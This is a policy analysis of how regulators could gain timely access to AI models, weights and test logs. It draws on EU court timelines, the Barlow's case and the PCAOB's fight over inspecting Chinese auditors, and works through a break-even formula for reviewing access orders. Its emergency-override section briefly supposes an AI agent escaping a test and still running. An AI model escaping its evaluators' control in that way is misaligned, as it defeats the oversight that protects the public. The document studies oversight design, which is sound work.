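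Even an interim application can take months. In the 2020 dispute over Facebook's documents, the court's president provisionally suspended the Commission's order after nine days but took three and a half months to decide the application. According to Lexploria, a database of court decisions, two ethanol companies, Alcogroup and Alcodis, asked the Commission in a letter on 21 April 2015 to stop examining documents from an inspection. They said the inspectors had already looked at papers drawn up for the companies' own defence. The Commission refused on 8 May, and the companies went to court on 29 May. They lost, and their appeal failed on 17 September, almost five months after the letter.

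American judges can sign an inspection warrant within a day if the agency has its papers ready. But in *Barlow's*, the workplace safety agency OSHA waited about three months after being refused entry before it went to court, and it got the order within weeks. OSHA can't wait indefinitely, because it must issue a citation within six months of a violation.

Refusals seem to be uncommon, though the evidence is thin. The Supreme Court in *Barlow's* expected the great majority of businesses to admit inspectors without a warrant, and OSHA had not shown it a widespread pattern of refusal. But that was in 1978, before owners knew they could refuse, and the Court admitted that its ruling might change their behavior. A workshop owner with little to hide also gains less by refusing than an AI developer with a valuable secret.

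### How long a model stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models' capabilities into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for anywhere near as long. Since February 2024 the leader has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was in the lead, according to Globaia, which publishes a dashboard based on Epoch's data.

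| Procedure | Time taken | Approximate number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| General Court judgment in a competition case (2025 average) | 32.5 months | 20 |
| General Court judgment in another direct action (2025 average) | 23.4 months | 15 |
| Appeal to the Court of Justice (2025 average) | 15.1 months | 9 |
| Facebook's application for interim relief (2020) | 3.5 months | 2 |
| OSHA's court order in *Barlow's* (1975) | 3.5 months | 2 |

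If evaluators had to wait for an ordinary judgment before getting access, perhaps 15 other models would have overtaken the one they received. Even a 20-day review would take up about two-fifths of the median time a model stays in the lead.

But a model can still do harm after another overtakes it. Customers may use it for months afterwards, and if it could write a working exploit before, it still can. Some findings also apply to its successors. A faulty network rule in a sandbox affects every model the developer tests there, and a weakness in the monitoring may last through several releases. The seven weeks matter most for questions about one model, especially whether the developer should release it.

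They also overstate how often a regulator has to start again. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI released five successors to GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026, about one every seven weeks. But some were modest updates, for which Charnock and colleagues consider light access sufficient.

Stolen weights also lose value over time. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A thief who stole a closed model would therefore soon be able to download one about as capable for free. The gap may be longer in a dangerous speciality such as hacking, and a rival that learned the developer's methods from the theft could benefit for much longer.

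### How China kept American audit inspectors out

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator whose inspection lists leaked to KPMG, checks the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress set it up in 2002 and gave it the power to inspect foreign auditors too. Foreign regulators had cooperated "with rare exceptions", according to a US government notice (GovInfo, 2021). China was the most important exception. The board could not inspect auditors there for well over a decade, according to Mondaq.

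Chinese authorities invoked state-secrets laws to restrict access to auditors' working papers, according to DLA Piper (2022). These papers can include contracts, bank records and details of a state-owned company's business. The PCAOB (2021) reported that the authorities also said it could see the papers only under an agreement between the two countries, but took positions that prevented any agreement from being completed or fully carried out. As a result, an audit firm in Shanghai could not comply with both US and Chinese requirements.

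The American rules gave the board access first, but China in effect made it wait for an agreement. The dispute had no neutral judge and, until Congress acted, no deadline. A procedure that requires review before access is hard to defend unless it has both a neutral judge and a deadline.

In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong signed audit reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total. Because of the refusals, the board could not fully inspect any of those firms. Even if few firms refuse, they may be the ones a regulator most needs to inspect.

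Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted in 2020 that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress responded that December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which threatened to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The threat worked indirectly, by putting pressure on companies that wanted American investors, whom China's government did not want them to lose.

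On 12 August 2022, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It set three conditions, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022):

- The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect.
- Inspectors would see complete papers and could keep what they needed.
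- They could interview anyone involved in the audits.

The board then sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks. It inspected eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, deliberately including kinds China had previously kept from it. The inspectors read thousands of pages on site, and Chinese authorities sent copies of selected papers halfway through the visit and at the end.

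In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing its inspections. Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) reported in *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* that about 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, no longer risked removal from American exchanges. Congress later shortened the time limit from three years to two. In September 2025 the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* still listed no findings of obstruction in force, so the access appears to have lasted.

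The PCAOB reported that the inspectors found serious faults in seven of the eight audits, including all four by KPMG Huazhen. In those seven, the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its work on a company's accounts or financial controls. A faulty audit doesn't mean that the company's published accounts were false. The PCAOB also chose audits that it considered risky, so the rate is weak evidence about Chinese audits in general.

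The board found similar numbers of problems when it first inspected firms in other countries. That suggests auditors tend to have these problems until someone inspects their work, whether in China or elsewhere. If so, investors probably relied on weak audits for years longer than necessary, though nobody knows how much money this cost them.

An AI developer could face the same conflict of laws. Its home government might forbid it to show a foreign regulator a model with military uses, even if European law required it. The Commission could then threaten to keep the model off the EU market, as Congress threatened to cut Chinese companies off from American investors. But the developer might leave the market voluntarily, as PetroChina did, and take its test records out of the regulator's reach.

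### A break-even calculation

A simple formula helps compare the losses from delay and from a leak. Suppose an independent review takes *t* days and each day of waiting causes a loss of *c*. With probability *q*, the reviewer narrows the regulator's access, for example by having it run tools on the developer's machines instead of receiving a copy of the weights. This lowers the chance of a leak from *p* to *p*′ but deprives the regulator of evidence worth *v*. A leak causes a loss of *L*.

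The expected loss under an access-first procedure is *pL*. Under a review-first procedure it has three parts: the cost of waiting, *ct*; the loss if the reviewer narrows access, *q*(*p*′*L* + *v*); and the loss if the reviewer leaves the order alone, (1 − *q*)*pL*. Review first is better if the total is smaller than *pL*, which simplifies to:

*q*[(*p* − *p*′)*L* − *v*] > *ct*

The left side is what the review is expected to save, and the right side is what the waiting costs.

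The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has measured most of these quantities. Suppose a regulator orders a copy of a model's weights, and reviewing the order first would take 20 days. There is a 30 percent chance that the reviewer would narrow the order, which would cut the chance of a leak from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A leak would cost €10 billion, and the narrower access would lose no useful evidence. Narrowing the order would then prevent an expected loss of €150 million, so a 30 percent chance of narrowing it is worth €45 million, or €2.25 million per day of review. If a day's delay costs less than that, reviewing the order before granting access is better. If narrower access would lose evidence worth €50 million, the break-even falls to €1.5 million a day.

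The answer depends heavily on what the regulator has asked for:

| Access ordered | Chance of a leak, before and after narrowing | Loss from a leak | Break-even cost of a day's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account for a model already on sale | 0.5% and 0.4% | €50 million | €750 |
| Logs of successful attacks | 2% and 0.5% | €500 million | €112,500 |
| A copy of the weights | 2% and 0.5% | €10 billion | €2.25 million |

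The table assumes the same 20 days, the same 30 percent chance of a narrower order and no lost evidence. To use it, a regulator has to estimate what a day's delay costs. Suppose an evaluation has a one in ten chance of finding a fault that the developer would then fix, and the fault does €10 million of damage a day while the model is in use. A day's delay then costs €1 million on average. At that cost, the regulator should wait for a review before it receives the weights, but not before it reads the logs or opens an account.

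The length of the review matters just as much. If the reviewer decided about the weights in five days, the break-even would rise to €9 million a day. If access had to wait 23.4 months for a judgment of the General Court, the break-even would fall to about €63,000 a day. The argument for review before access therefore depends on a fast reviewer, and pausing access until an ordinary court has ruled would rarely be worthwhile.

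### What the formula leaves out

Waiting has another cost because a developer might change or delete evidence during the review. If there is a 10 percent chance that the developer destroys evidence worth €100 million, the expected loss is €10 million, and the break-even for the weights falls from €2.25 million to €1.75 million a day. If an order to preserve the test environment cut that chance to 2 percent, the break-even would only fall to €2.15 million a day.

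The formula also treats the chance of a narrower order as fixed, but the developer can change it by choosing when to object. If refusing costs nothing and keeps a profitable model free from scrutiny for another 20 days, a developer will object to safe orders as well as dangerous ones. If the reviewer then narrows only 3 percent of disputed orders, the break-even for the weights drops to €225,000 a day. Making developers pay for the delay when their objections are plainly unfounded would discourage such objections.

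For an unreleased model, the regulator could make the developer wait to launch until the evaluation was over. The public would not be using the model during the dispute, so the delay would mostly hurt the developer, giving it a reason to raise only serious objections. But this requirement would also let a slow regulator hold up the launch, and the regulator may take its time if it loses nothing by waiting.

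The calculation should include the harm to outsiders from both a leak and a delay. A developer that counted only its own €1 billion of a €10 billion loss would reach a break-even of €225,000 a day, a tenth of the right figure, and would give too little weight to a leak. But it would also ignore most of the damage its model did to others while the regulator waited. These mistakes have opposite effects, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A reviewer would have to estimate the harm to everyone, which the usual EU test for interim relief does not require a judge to do.

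The least certain number is the reduction in the chance of a leak. The known breaches at regulators do not establish a leak rate for any kind of access, let alone the difference between two kinds. If the reduction were 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.5, the break-even for the weights would be €150,000 a day; if it were 5 points, it would be €7.5 million. When reasonable people disagree this much about one term, they can use the formula to identify that term but not to settle the dispute.

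### View first, copy later

A rule could let the regulator start work at once on the developer's machines but require a reviewer to approve anything before it leaves the building. The inspections in Hong Kong followed roughly this order. Inspectors read material on site first and obtained copies later, although no independent reviewer approved the copies.

Letting evaluators view material on site while they wait for copies greatly reduces the cost of a review. Suppose a day without any access costs €5 million. That is more than the break-even of €2.25 million, so a full review before access would not be worthwhile. But if on-site viewing gives evaluators nine-tenths of what they need, a day's wait for the copies costs only €500,000, and reviewing the copies is worthwhile. Many evaluations would not need this review, since evidence from closed models suggests that evaluators seldom need to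 take the weights away.

The rule would need to define a copy broadly enough to include notes, screenshots and the model's answers, since one answer from a model without safeguards may be a working exploit. It should also cover live connections, so that nobody could avoid the rule by streaming the logs to Brussels. Even then, evaluators would remember what they had read. Alcogroup complained about this kind of harm, because inspectors had already seen the papers and its lawyers could not undo that. A developer would therefore need a short chance to object before evaluators view a few items, such as a method that an expert could grasp at a glance.

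A regulator would not accept a reviewer who never released any material. The PCAOB insisted on keeping papers because it had to support its findings later. If the Commission wanted to fine a developer, it would need the log entries that proved the violation, and the developer would probably dispute a summary that only officials had written.

### Fixed deadlines

The EU's rules on platform data and public emergencies already set short deadlines, but mostly for companies and regulators, not courts. A deadline for the reviewer also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses it. If access then begins automatically, a developer with a good objection suffers because the reviewer was slow. If the order lapses, developers have a reason to complicate every dispute.

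A default that depended on the kind of access would avoid both problems. After, say, ten days without a ruling, the evaluators could go on viewing material at the developer's site, but the copies would have to stay there until the reviewer decided. Neither side would then get everything it wanted by delaying. A reviewer can't examine a whole network in ten days, though, so the developer would have to describe the specific weakness at the start and propose a safer method.

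### Emergency override

Even ten days would be too long if an agent had just escaped from a test and might still be running, because a regulator would need the logs within hours. If each day of delay cost €20 million, a 20-day review would cost €400 million to save an expected €45 million.

Surveillance law has long allowed officials to act in an emergency and justify themselves soon afterwards. In the United States, the attorney general can approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. In Britain, a senior judge must review an urgent interception warrant within three working days. If the judge refuses to approve the warrant, the judge can order officials to destroy what they collected.

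Destroying the material is a weaker remedy for an AI developer, because a thief may already have copied it. An emergency order should therefore normally let officials view material but not copy the weights. Copying them would seldom help officials stop a running agent anyway. A regulator might also call every evaluation an emergency. To discourage this, it could be required to give written reasons the same day and to publish each year how often it used the power and how often the reviewer disagreed.

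### A cleared specialist judge

To decide quickly, a reviewer has to understand the technology and be allowed to see secrets. The American surveillance court is a partial model. Its 11 federal judges are used to reading secret applications and can decide quickly, but they normally hear only from the government. The court approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

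In a dispute over access to a model, the judge would hear from the developer why a connection might be unsafe. The regulator could show the judge its planned tests in private, because the developer could cheat if it saw them. An independent engineer could then advise the judge on whether the tests needed the access the regulator wanted.

The General Court could probably provide such judges without a new institution. Since September 2025 it has assigned intellectual property cases to seven of its chambers and staff disputes to three, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It also has a special procedure for material that affects the security of the EU or a member state. But only seven cases about digital markets and services reached the court in 2025, and the Commission has not yet announced an access decision for an AI model. Judges who heard only these cases would get little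 practice, so it would be better to choose a few who also handle other security cases and keep one of them on call for urgent disputes.
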